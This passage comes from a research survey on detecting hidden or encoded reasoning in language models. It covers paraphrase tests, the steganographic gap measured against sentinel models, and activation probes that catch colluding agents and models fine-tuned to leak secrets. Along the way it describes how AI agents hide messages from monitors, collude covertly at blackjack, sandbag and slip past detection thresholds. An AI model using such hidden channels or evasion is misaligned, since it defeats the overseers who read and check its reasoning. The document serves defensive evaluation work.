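An evaluator can also show the text to a language model and ask whether it looks suspicious, which needs little or no training data. Yan and colleagues consider detection with large language models promising but underexplored. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asked it to classify a new sentence.

It helps to give the judge a scale, because a vague question about suspicion tends to get a vague answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. *Legibility* is whether a person who speaks the user's language could follow the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether the chain contains every step needed to reach the answer. A chain that follows several wrong paths may still be perfectly legible, and a chain in a language the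 user doesn't speak can get full marks for coverage if a translation would reveal all the steps.

Coverage is probably the more useful score for an evaluator who suspects hidden reasoning. If a model solves a hard problem and its chain of thought lacks a crucial step, the model must have done that step some other way. It might have encoded the step in its wording, but it might equally have done it in its internal computation, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

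Anwar and colleagues object more generally that judges of this kind rely on text looking abnormal, which is an unreliable sign of hidden content. Hidden content can look entirely normal, as in the email about the supplier, and strange text can be a harmless product of training. A judge that flags text more readily will therefore miss fewer hidden messages but raise more false alarms.

The evaluator can measure both errors by planting messages in some outputs, mixing these with clean ones and counting the judge's mistakes. The test should use the same prompt that the evaluator will use in practice, not one that tells the judge to look for a hidden message, as the prompts to GPT-6 Astra did in the image test. The rarity of hidden messages is a problem here too, because if a judge flags 5% of ordinary reasoning as suspicious and one chain in 1,000 contains a hidden message, at most about 2%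 of its alarms will be correct.

Judges are still useful alongside paraphrasing. According to Anwar and colleagues, neither judges nor classical statistical detectors can find perfectly secure messages, but both can find some messages that survive paraphrasing. For instance, an odd choice of examples might survive a rewrite, and a careful reader might still notice it.

### Odd wording in o3 and in Emergence's agents

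The strange passage from OpenAI's o3 that Anwar and colleagues reproduce comes from 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues. A legibility judge would rightly give it a low score because a person can't follow it, but the score wouldn't explain why the model wrote that way.

Odd words in a model's output have at least three possible explanations. They may have acquired a stable private meaning that helps the model reach its answer, which would make them encoded reasoning. They may be filler that helps only by making the text longer. Or they may do nothing, and have persisted because training rewarded right answers and didn't penalise the wording. An evaluator could check whether a particular word always appears in similar circumstances. That would be a clue that the word has a meaning, but people also say "you know" in predictable places without meaning anything by it. To distinguish the three explanations,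 the evaluator has to change the words and see whether the model's answers get worse.

A more public case came in September 2026 from Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. According to *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which discusses a Guardian report, Emergence placed agents in simulated towns where they held roles, earned money and voted. Within days they were inventing phrases and shorthand. One agent, running on a model from the French company Mistral, warned its colleagues that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would consult the record of their actions. Other agents picked up the phrase, and it appeared more than 5,000 times.

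Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that nobody had instructed the agents to create these conventions. The agents ran on models from several companies. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that up to half of the messages became unintelligible to people. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts and was reminded of *Finnegans Wake*. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that being able to observe a system doesn't mean being able to understand it.

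Anybody could see the phrase about the ledger in the logs, and people worked out what it meant, so "secret" is the wrong word for it, as SmarterArticles argues in its title. Slang can baffle outsiders without being meant to exclude them. Much of what hospital staff say to each other would be unintelligible to a visitor, but they talk that way because it is quick.

A phrase with an innocent explanation could still carry a hidden message. If an agent can end a message with "the ledger remembers" or leave it out without anyone minding, that choice can encode one bit. Agents that have worked together for days also have a shared history from which a private convention could develop, as Dineen and colleagues found in their experiments. The transcripts alone can't show whether any agent used the phrase this way. More controlled experiments could help evaluators learn what ordinary slang among agents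 looks like. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in populations of agents.

### Why clean reasoning is hard to collect

Statistical detectors and judges both depend on some idea of what normal text looks like. Dimgba and Williams knew which of their texts were clean because they had added the messages themselves, but an evaluator examining a model's chains of thought does not know which are clean. Anwar and colleagues call the problem circular, because assembling a set of clean chains requires knowing which chains contain hidden content, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

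The obvious substitutes all have faults. Chains from another model are unsuitable because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. A detector trained on a model with plainer prose would flag o3's normal writing style. Chains from an earlier version of the same model are a closer match, but training changes a model's reasoning in many legitimate ways. The later version may check its work more often or write more tersely, and a detector would flag these changes along with any hidden code.

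The evaluator also can't use the model's own word probabilities as the reference. Like the check by Rinberg and colleagues, this comparison could expose a tampered server but not a model that had learned during training to hide messages. The relative entropy between such a model's outputs and its own probabilities would be zero, however much hidden information the outputs contained.

Statistical detection is therefore most useful when someone can independently supply clean examples, such as routine reports in a fixed format or text from a trusted copy of a model. For reasoning, Anwar and colleagues suggest screening first with statistical methods that need little compute, then measuring the *steganographic gap*, which is how much more a text helps the receiver with a task than it helps a comparable model that doesn't know the code.

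## Testing whether a model relies on hidden content

If a model's chain of thought contains a code that helps the model reach its answers, destroying the code should make the answers worse. A reader who knows the code should also get more help from the text than an equally capable reader who doesn't. An evaluator can test for either effect without finding the code, and without the collection of reasoning known to contain no hidden messages that statistical detectors need. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out other causes of these effects.

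### When the tester knows the code

Schulz and colleagues had an easier version of this problem because they chose the code themselves. They asked models to do a hidden computation while writing an ordinary answer, and to record each intermediate result in the form of that answer. One computation was a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to say which cup hides the ball at the end. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model can follow only a limited number of moves internally, so in a long enough game it has to write down the ball's position.

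In ten-move games, no model found the ball more often when it kept disguised notes than when it answered at once. In their notes, models usually recorded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than guessing, although they could copy almost every position correctly if the prompt supplied it. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few moves internally and wrote down the results, but didn't read them back to work out the next move.

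The researchers also tested reliance more directly, by changing one recorded value and checking whether the error spread. Suppose a model has noted that the ball is under cup 3, and the tester changes the note to cup 4. If the model continues from cup 4 and names the wrong cup at the end, it was relying on its notes. If it still names the right cup, it was tracking the ball some other way.

Disguised notes did help GPT-5.5 when it hid them in the answer to a packing problem, a list of many arbitrary combinations of items. The model had to track a yes-or-no value through 24 steps. It gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately and 50% for a coin toss. Extra text can help a model regardless of what the text says, but GPT-5.5 also recorded all 24 intermediate values correctly, so the notes are a much better explanation for the improvement. The other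 eight models in this test failed.

This kind of evidence is strong because the tester can point to the exact value that affected the answer. An evaluator who doesn't know the code can't do that, but can instead change as much of the wording as possible while keeping the meaning, and see whether the answers change.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger tested whether reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for right answers, had taught Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to store information in the wording or layout of its reasoning. He took 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of the model had solved a maths problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *base model*, the version that existed before reinforcement learning, one to imitate the original chains and the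 other to imitate the paraphrases.

Both copies then solved problems from MATH, writing all of their own reasoning. If the model had relied heavily on a code in the original wording, only the first copy could have learned it, so that copy should have scored higher. Their scores were very close. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning did not contribute significantly to the model's performance on MATH.

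A simpler test would be to interrupt the model as it reasons, paraphrase what it has written so far, and let it continue from the paraphrase. Roger tried a preliminary version, and the answers got worse. But he had also found that cutting the reasoning into chunks could lower accuracy by itself. The unfamiliar style of the paraphrase may also lower accuracy, even if the model never used a code. Training the model on the paraphrases lets it adapt to the new style before the test.

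If the model could solve the problems without reasoning, damaging the reasoning would make no difference, and the result would mean little. To check this, Roger trained one base model to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the written reasoning was necessary, and its length alone didn't explain why it helped.

Roger also deleted random words from the chains before training a smaller base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. A fragile code in the chains could explain this, but so could the loss of a fifth of the words from plain English. Roger called the evidence ambiguous. Deleting words lowered accuracy about as much with paraphrased chains as with the originals, so explaining the drop does not require a code in the original wording.

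Two variations gave broadly similar results. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each chain in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, and the trained model did slightly worse. In the other, weaker base models scored much lower overall but did about as well with paraphrases as with originals.

### How much a small difference could conceal

Roger later roughly estimated the most that encoded reasoning could have contributed without the test detecting it. After reading the paraphrases, he thought it would be very surprising if they had broken less than 20% of the connection between the original wording and the reasoning. If they had broken exactly 20%, the code's full contribution to accuracy would be five times the observed difference. He put that contribution at about 7 percentage points, which implies an observed difference of about 1.4 points. By comparison, written reasoning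 as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

By the same calculation, a 5-point difference on a new model would allow a 25-point contribution, and Roger said he would find a difference of that size very concerning. He also pointed out that the estimate ignores diminishing returns. A small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit, in which case accuracy would be a poor guide to how much of the reasoning was hidden.

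Sampling error makes the limit less precise. Each score came from about 1,500 answers, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is between one and two points if accuracy was between 50% and 90%. A true difference of 3 points would therefore be unsurprising, and multiplying it by five gives 15 points. That is still much less than the total benefit of reasoning, but it is about twice the 7 points Roger estimated.

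The 20% is a judgement, and the limit depends heavily on it. If the paraphraser had broken only 5% of the connection, the same observed difference would allow a contribution of 28 points. If it had broken none, the test would set no limit.

### What paraphrasing left intact

Anwar and colleagues argue that both possible results of this test are hard to interpret. If the two trained models do equally well, the original reasoning may have contained no code. Alternatively, a code may have survived paraphrasing, so that both models could learn it, or there may have been too few examples for either model to learn it. If the model trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have destroyed a code, dropped a necessary step, or produced text that is harder to imitate.

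Roger had acknowledged most of this. He said that a lower score could have causes other than encoded reasoning, and that a code carried by the meaning of the text would survive paraphrasing, though he guessed that such codes were as rare in current models as codes in the wording. He wanted to see other paraphrasers tried, and agreed that it would be interesting to repeat the experiment on reasoning written under a tighter length limit, which might push a model to compress its reasoning more. The main disagreement is about how much a paraphraser can be trusted to remove. Roger thought the remaining uncertainty was small enough to bound, whereas Anwar and colleagues think it makes the method poor.

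The researchers planted six codes in summaries of loan applications to measure what paraphrasing removes. Each code encoded the applicant's nationality for a trained decoder, and in this artificial data set nationality determined whether the application should succeed. Two codes used formatting, two used word choice or sentence form, and two used meaning, such as whether the summary presented the facts favourably. The researchers tried a light paraphraser, adapted from Roger's instructions, and an aggressive one instructed to disrupt every channel it could. The table shows how often the decoder still made the right decision, compared with about 50% for guessing.

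| Where the code was | No paraphrasing | Light paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first code | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second code | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the fall from 100% towards 50% measures how much of a code the paraphraser removed, the light paraphraser removed all of one code, about a third of another and less than a tenth of the other four. Only two of the six codes would have met Roger's 20% assumption.

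The aggressive paraphraser removed much more, but it also damaged the content. A model that compared the summaries before and after paraphrasing rated 16% as having lost or changed important information. In one case, a year's expenses became a month's, making the applicant's spending appear twelve times as high. On summaries with no planted code, the aggressive paraphraser lowered the accuracy of decisions from 69% to 66%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that should be rejected and rose on the others, because the vaguer summaries had lost some of the unfavorable information. An evaluator running a paraphrase test could easily mistake this damage for the loss of a code.

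The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it failed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anwar and colleagues note that they planted clear, reliable codes, whereas a code that emerges during training may be noisier and easier to destroy. A loan summary also gives more choice about what to mention than the solution to a maths problem does. So Roger's result still counts against the idea that reinforcement learning had filled the model's mathematical reasoning with code in its wording. Roger said some people had expected this because they thought plain English was an inefficient way to think.

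A negative result means that the model's performance on the tested problems probably doesn't depend much on features that this paraphraser removes. A positive result is a reason to investigate, first whether the paraphrases lost any reasoning, and then whether the same paraphraser makes reasoning less useful even when it is known to contain no hidden code.

### The test in Anthropic's system cards

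Anthropic reported using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's February 2026 system card. Two months later, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported an evaluation to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Extended thinking is the company's name for its models' chains of thought. "Ruling out" is a strong phrase for any test of this kind, because a paraphrase test can show that the wording probably doesn't contribute much, but it can't exclude a code in the meaning or one that the model uses only on other tasks.

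The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on encoded content. It instead has a section on how easily others can monitor the chain of thought, which covers the model's control over its reasoning, a set of monitoring tests and findings from the UK AI Security Institute. These are useful, but they don't test whether the model relies on hidden content. A model that cannot change the style of its reasoning on request may still rely on a habit of wording it picked up in training.

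A reliance test would have been especially interesting for that model because Anthropic describes its reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Paraphrasing the jargon into plain English could help show whether the model relied on it. But the paraphraser would have to understand the jargon, and a mistranslation could lower performance just as removing a hidden code would.

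### Measuring the steganographic gap

Measuring the steganographic gap doesn't require removing the code. The gap compares how much a text helps the receiver with how much it helps a *sentinel*, a trusted model that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues reason that nobody uses steganography for its own sake, so a hidden message should eventually help the receiver do something and should help the sentinel less.

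Let *X* be a task, *Y* its right answer and *Z* the text under suspicion. The evaluator chooses a utility *u*, which scores a response against the right answer. If *V* is the set of all the ways in which a given agent could turn what it sees into a response, the best average score it can achieve without the text is

*U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = max<sub>*d* in *V*</sub> E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))],

where E denotes an average over tasks. With the text, it is

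*U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = max<sub>*d* in *V*</sub> E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))].

The *usable information* in the text is the improvement:

*I*<sub>V</sub> = *U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*).

This depends on the reader as well as the text. A page of French contains no usable information for somebody who reads only English, however much it tells a French speaker. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers,

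Δ = *I*<sub>rec</sub> − *I*<sub>sen</sub>,

and the normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

Δ / *I*<sub>rec</sub> = 1 − *I*<sub>sen</sub> / *I*<sub>rec</sub>.

Suppose both models get 40% of a set of questions right without the text. The text raises the receiver's score to 90% and the sentinel's to 50%. The receiver has gained 50 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is 0.8, because those 40 points are four-fifths of the receiver's gain.

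When the text is a chain of thought, the model that wrote it is also the receiver. The evaluator gives the question and the chain to both models and tells them to answer immediately, so that neither can solve the problem by writing new reasoning. The evaluator also measures how well each model answers when given only the question.

### A worked example with coin flips

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a simple task in which a model must work out which side of a coin is up after a series of flips. They trained one version of a model to reason openly, a second to write one code word for heads and another for tails, and a third to use two code words for each side. Each version could act as the receiver or the sentinel.

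The version with four code words gained 0.52 in accuracy, or 52 points, from its own reasoning. A sentinel that had learned two of the four code words gained 0.37 from the same text, so the normalised gap was

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 = 0.29.

The sentinel that had learned none of the code words got almost nothing from the text, and the gap rose to 0.92. When the receiver and sentinel were the same version, the gap was about zero, as it should be.

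Just counting the code words missing from the sentinel's vocabulary would not have captured a large difference between two cases. Two words were missing in both, but the gap was 0.70 when the version with two code words was the receiver and the openly reasoning version was the sentinel, compared with 0.29 in the other case. The sentinel in that other case had half the vocabulary, which evidently let it follow much of the reasoning.

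The measure also rose steadily as the researchers enciphered more of the words in the sentinel's copy of a text. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and the gap grew with the number of training examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may partly decipher one another's codes, but they also consider whether stricter safeguards in the newer models explain the difference. An evaluator who uses only a sentinel closely related to the receiver could therefore underestimate how much a text hides from other readers.

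### Hidden information that anyone can read

A model can encode information without hiding it. In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries. Nationality determined the right decision, but training penalised any explicit mention of it. The model learned to use a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of the other, and it reached about 90% accuracy. A fair comparison of income with expenses would have achieved only 70%.

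The untrained version of the model served as the sentinel. With the summaries, both models predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. This was a gain of 11 points for the receiver and about 22 for the sentinel, which had started from a lower score, so the normalised gap was −1.00. The summaries were biased, but any capable reader could see which decision they favoured, so the researchers don't classify them as steganography. An evaluator should still object to them, because a gap of zero or less means that the sentinel could use the information too, even if the information shouldn't have influenced the decision.

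The result also shows why the evaluator should look at all four scores before trusting the ratio. A weaker sentinel can produce a negative gap just because it gains more from an ordinary explanation, and this could cancel out a positive gap from hidden content. The ratio also becomes unstable when the receiver gains little, because the denominator is then small and a few points of chance error can change the ratio greatly.

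When the researchers asked about the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, neither model could extract usable information from the summaries. The model that wrote them had learned to let nationality affect its tone but couldn't infer nationality from that tone. So a model's failure to decode its own text doesn't prove that it put nothing there. Anwar and colleagues add that earlier work on a similar task found a second stage. After much longer training, the model switched from a tone anyone could read to a private code that produced a positive gap.

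### Giving the sentinel a better chance

The formulas use the best score that each model could achieve, but an evaluator can only measure what the models do with a particular prompt. Underestimating the sentinel makes the gap too large, and underestimating the receiver makes it too small. One remedy is to have the sentinel reason for longer. In the coin-flip task, Anwar and colleagues made the sentinel keep reasoning about the suspicious text until it had used a set number of tokens. As they raised that number, the sentinel worked out the meaning of the code words more often and the gap shrank.

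The six planted codes from the paraphrase experiment show how a gap can be misleading. The sentinel had learned to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, and got 68% of decisions right on new ones. All six codes produced a positive gap, from 27 to 52 points. For one of the formatting codes, however, the sentinel's accuracy was only 48%, because the unfamiliar style led it to approve almost everything. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65% and reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35. The other 17 points or so had come from the effect of the unfamiliar style on the sentinel.

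The same remedy didn't work for one of the codes carried by the meaning of the text, which had also produced a gap of about 50 points. Those summaries included invented risk categories, which the receiver had learned to ignore but which misled the sentinel. The large gap was probably real in that case, since the text helped the receiver as well as misleading the sentinel.

Measuring the gap detected all six codes, including the two that paraphrasing couldn't remove. The comparison slightly overstates how well the method works, because the researchers knew what the codes were about and chose a question that depended on it. An evaluator investigating an unfamiliar model would have to guess the subject.

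The gap can also help train a better paraphraser. A paraphraser can close the gap by making the text useless to the receiver or by making it useful to the sentinel, and only the second reveals what the text contained. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for reducing the gap and penalised it whenever its paraphrase changed the receiver's answer. On the coin-flip task, the model nearly eliminated the gap by putting the hidden information into a form the sentinel could use. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for reducing the gap, didn't substantially help the sentinel. The result is encouraging, but the task had only four code words and two possible answers.

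### When the gap can be measured

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the method:

- The evaluator can intercept the text and show the same text to the receiver and the sentinel.
- The evaluator can observe and score what they do with it in a controlled setting, without dangerous or irreversible consequences.
- The hidden content affects their behaviour within the period of the test.

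Chains of thought usually meet all three conditions. An evaluator can give a saved chain to any number of models, run their answers in an isolated environment and see the effect at once. A message to an unknown human accomplice fails the first condition, because the evaluator can't show it to the accomplice and measure what changes. A message with instructions for an agent to wait six months fails the third, because its effect isn't immediate.

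Even when the conditions hold, the result applies only to the question the evaluator asked. In one experiment, researchers used a cipher that changed letters but left numbers alone. When they asked models for the answers to maths problems, the gap was near zero because the numbers were enough to follow the working. The researchers also added remarks to some chains suggesting that the model appeared to realise it was being tested. When they asked whether a chain contained such a remark, the gap increased sharply as the cipher covered more of the text.

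The gap depends on how hidden content affects the task, which can be an advantage. A developer's watermark produces no gap if it is unrelated to the task, whereas a statistical detector may flag it. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, whereas limits on capacity treat every bit alike. However, the evaluator needs to know which decision matters and what the right answer is.

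The method can also work on messages that no statistical detector could find. Suppose half the texts in a set contain hidden messages and the task is to identify them. A receiver that always identifies them correctly scores 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points over guessing. The best possible sentinel scores (1 + TV)/2, where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different the two kinds of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Its gain is TV/2, so the normalised gap is 1 − TV. If TV is 0.2, the sentinel is right 60% of the time and the gap is 0.8. With perfectly secure steganography, TV is 0 and the gap is 1, its maximum.

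### Why no set of questions is complete

Anwar and colleagues also prove that the gap can be zero even when a message contains hidden information. Suppose the sender knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and how a fair coin landed. The hidden message encodes only whether the answer matches the coin, with heads standing for yes. If the test doesn't reveal how the coin landed, the message doesn't help the receiver work out the answer, so the gap is zero. If the receiver and the sentinel can both see the coin, the receiver can work out the answer exactly, but the sentinel still can't.

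In practice, the missing piece could be any fact available in real use but not in the test, such as the contents of a live website or a sign that the test is over. Evaluators should therefore reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as possible, though an agent with internet access may encounter more situations than anyone can reproduce.

A second proof shows that no finite list of questions can exclude every hidden message. However many questions the evaluator asks, a sender can hide a fact that is independent of all the answers. The message then helps with none of them, and the gap is zero on every question except one about that fact. But a message that produces no gap on a long list of questions is useless for all the tasks on it, so it makes sense to start with the harms that would matter most.

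A receiver with information about the test could also perform as if the text didn't help it. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than ordinary sandbagging, because a model that made no use of its own reasoning would attract attention. To avoid detection, the receiver would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the evaluator can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. That seems right for current models, but a much more capable receiver might estimate a typical sentinel's ability well enough to match it.

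Capable systems are also harder to test. An evaluator testing a superintelligence might have no trusted sentinel of similar ability, and a weaker one would miss things that nobody had hidden. An advanced proof could help its author and baffle the sentinel even if it contained no hidden meaning. A positive gap shows that the text contains useful information that the sentinel can't use, but not why. If the gap persists with stronger sentinels and more computation, a code becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in ability. If the gap is zero and both models were doing their best, the evaluator can conclude that the sentinel could use whatever helped the receiver with those tasks.

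### Looking for the ability through transfer learning

A model might be able to reason in hidden form even if it hasn't done so in any text the evaluator has collected. Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026) examines whether a given model has this ability. In transfer learning, training on one task changes how well a model does another, as learning Spanish makes Italian easier.

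Transfer is only indirect evidence of an ability. If training on one task helps with another, the two probably share a skill, but it may not be the one the evaluator is interested in. Steganographic reasoning combines hiding information with reasoning illegibly, and models learn these skills much more easily separately. When Schulz and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, it learned to reason illegibly almost at once and to hide supplied values within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on both together, it still encoded only 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer that came from only one of the two skills would therefore be little evidence that a model can combine them.

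A positive transfer result would therefore need controls for each of the easier skills. With those controls, the result could support the claim that a model has the ability or is close to acquiring it, but not the claim that the model uses it. A negative result could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the ability doesn't carry over to the test task.

The choice of cover could also change the result. The same Qwen model that failed with ordinary maths answers learned to hide its reasoning in packing problems within about twenty training steps when the researchers rewarded each correctly encoded value. When they rewarded only the final answer, the 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing in the time allowed, but by step 30 a 397-billion-parameter model was using the code from its instructions to reach the right answer every time. A negative result with one cover therefore doesn't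 rule out hidden reasoning with another, and an evaluator would need to repeat the test after further training or with a larger model.

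## Checking the model's internal activity

An evaluator with access to the model itself can examine the computation that produced its text. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from the activations in the last layer. If a model writes "can" to signal yes and "is able to" to signal no, the yes or no must therefore affect its activations before it writes the phrase.

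Information can be present in a model's activations without anyone being able to read it. Finding it there also doesn't prove that the model is leaking it. If a prompt contains a password, the model's activations will contain some trace of it, even if the output reveals nothing about it.

An evaluator can also check the model's internal activity for an aim to hide something. A model that follows an instruction to deceive has to keep track of that instruction, but a model that learned in training to hide information, as CycleGAN's networks did, may have no such aim.

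Anthropic considers these checks increasingly urgent because reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### How to build a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise colluding AI agents. Their training examples came from simulated committees, in which four agents discussed a choice, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then voted. In half of the runs, two agents had secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel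 for planning. The researchers kept only the 36 of 50 runs in which both agents had clearly followed these instructions.

They recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, using layers in the middle of the model. In Qwen3-32B, one of the four open-weight models they tested, each layer's list contains 5,120 numbers. They put these numbers on a common scale and used logistic regression to find a weight for each. The probe's score for a new agent is

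*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*z*<sub>d</sub>,

where the *z*s are the rescaled activations and the *w*s are the weights. A high score means that the agent's activity resembles a colluder's.

A perfect result on the training examples would mean almost nothing, because a probe with 5,120 weights could almost certainly separate 144 examples (36 runs with four agents each) perfectly even if the labels were random. The researchers therefore trained on 16 subject areas and tested on a seventeenth, where the best methods separated collusive from honest runs almost perfectly. They also trained a control probe to tell apart two random groups of honest agents. It did little better than guessing, so the procedure wasn't creating differences where none existed.

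To use a probe as an alarm, the evaluator also needs a threshold. One way to set it is to run the probe on many honest examples and choose a score that only 1% of them exceed. One of the methods for Llama-3.1-70B scored a random collusive run higher than a random honest run 92% of the time on six new kinds of task, including code review and news writing. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, it caught only 38% of the collusive ones.

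A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Rose and colleagues cite a later study by Das and colleagues in which agents learned they were being monitored. The probes still ranked the agents well, but sometimes caught far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. Evaluators should therefore recheck the threshold under the conditions in which they will use the probe.

### Reading a secret from a fine-tuned model

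In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned (trained further) to leak a secret from the prompt through fluent answers. Fine-tuning changes a model's writing anyway, so they doubted that statistical tests of the text would reliably expose the leak and used probes instead.

The probe tests covered two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The researchers fine-tuned each model in two ways, by adjusting all its parameters and by LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of additional parameters. They then recorded activations at four layers while the models answered 1,000 prompts, each containing a different four-letter secret. The prompts differed in style from those used for fine-tuning. The researchers needed the original models as a comparison because any model's activations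 contain some information about a secret in its prompt.

One type of probe required knowledge of the code. The researchers trained 32 of these at each layer, one for each bit of the encoded secret. At the final layer, the probes predicted 95–100% of the bits correctly in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the originals. One of the four codes was an exception. At earlier layers, the probes' accuracy was generally similar in the fine-tuned and original models.

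The model calculates its next word in the final layer, so a probe there may be reading a choice the model has nearly made. The result is good evidence that the secret influenced the wording, but weaker evidence that an evaluator could detect a plan well before the model carries it out.

The other type of probe didn't require the code. It used activations from the whole answer to estimate a numerical representation of the secret. The researchers compared the estimate with the true representation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The match was closer for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, though the difference was less clear for the fully fine-tuned Ministral. This test is more realistic because an evaluator rarely knows the code, but someone still has to supply examples with known secrets to train the probe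 and guess what sort of information the model might be leaking.

A model trained only to leak secrets might be unusually easy to catch, so Westphal and colleagues repeated the test on models whose fine-tuning data included 25% ordinary instructions and answers. The probes for individual bits were at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 combinations of model, training method and code. The other probes again did better on these models than on the original models in every case. In one case, the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

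In another control, the researchers scrambled the secret so that nobody could recover it from the answers. The probes for individual bits then clearly beat the comparison in only three of eight cases. The probes that estimated the secret itself still did better on the fine-tuned models, except for the fully fine-tuned Ministral. A probe can therefore find a trace of a secret that no reader could decode from the output. But the evaluator may need the original model to interpret the result. In one case, the similarity was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the original model.

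### Agents that collude at blackjack

The Oxford team behind the committee experiment, supervised by Schroeder de Witt, also tested its probes on blackjack. A blackjack player can gain an advantage by counting cards, because the odds improve when many high cards remain in the deck. Four agents played in each game. Before each of 20 games, two of them privately invented a new code. One then kept the count and signalled it to the other through small talk, and the other was supposed to bet accordingly. In another 20 games, all four agents played honestly.

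Language models that read only the table talk had trouble telling collusive games from honest ones. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusive games and none of the honest ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games. Sonnet classified every game correctly when it had a description of the threat and examples of similar card counting, but few evaluators would have such examples in advance. With examples from the committees, which were also the probes' training data, it flagged 11 of the 20 collusive games and no honest ones.

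The probes' training data also contained no blackjack games. Rose and colleagues tried several ways of combining the agents' activity into one score for each game. The table shows how often a randomly chosen collusive game scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Basis of the score | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
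| Highest probe score of any agent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |
| Gap between the top two and bottom two probe scores | 99% | 99% | 87% | 40% |
| Similarity between the agents' activations | 100% | 100% | 76% | 99% |
| Classifier given all four agents' activations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

Every model had at least one method that worked almost perfectly, but no single method was best for all models. An evaluator would have to choose one before knowing which would work. The sample is also small, so a method that raised no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 14%.

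In the study's published figures, the highest score of any one agent was enough to identify nearly all the collusive games for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, comparing the agents worked far better than looking for the most suspicious one. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора — и обманули систему слежения*, a Russian news report on the study, states that the signal appeared only when the researchers monitored both colluding agents at once, but that description fits only GPT-OSS-20B. An evaluator still has good reason to monitor every agent, since nobody knows in advance which ones are colluding.

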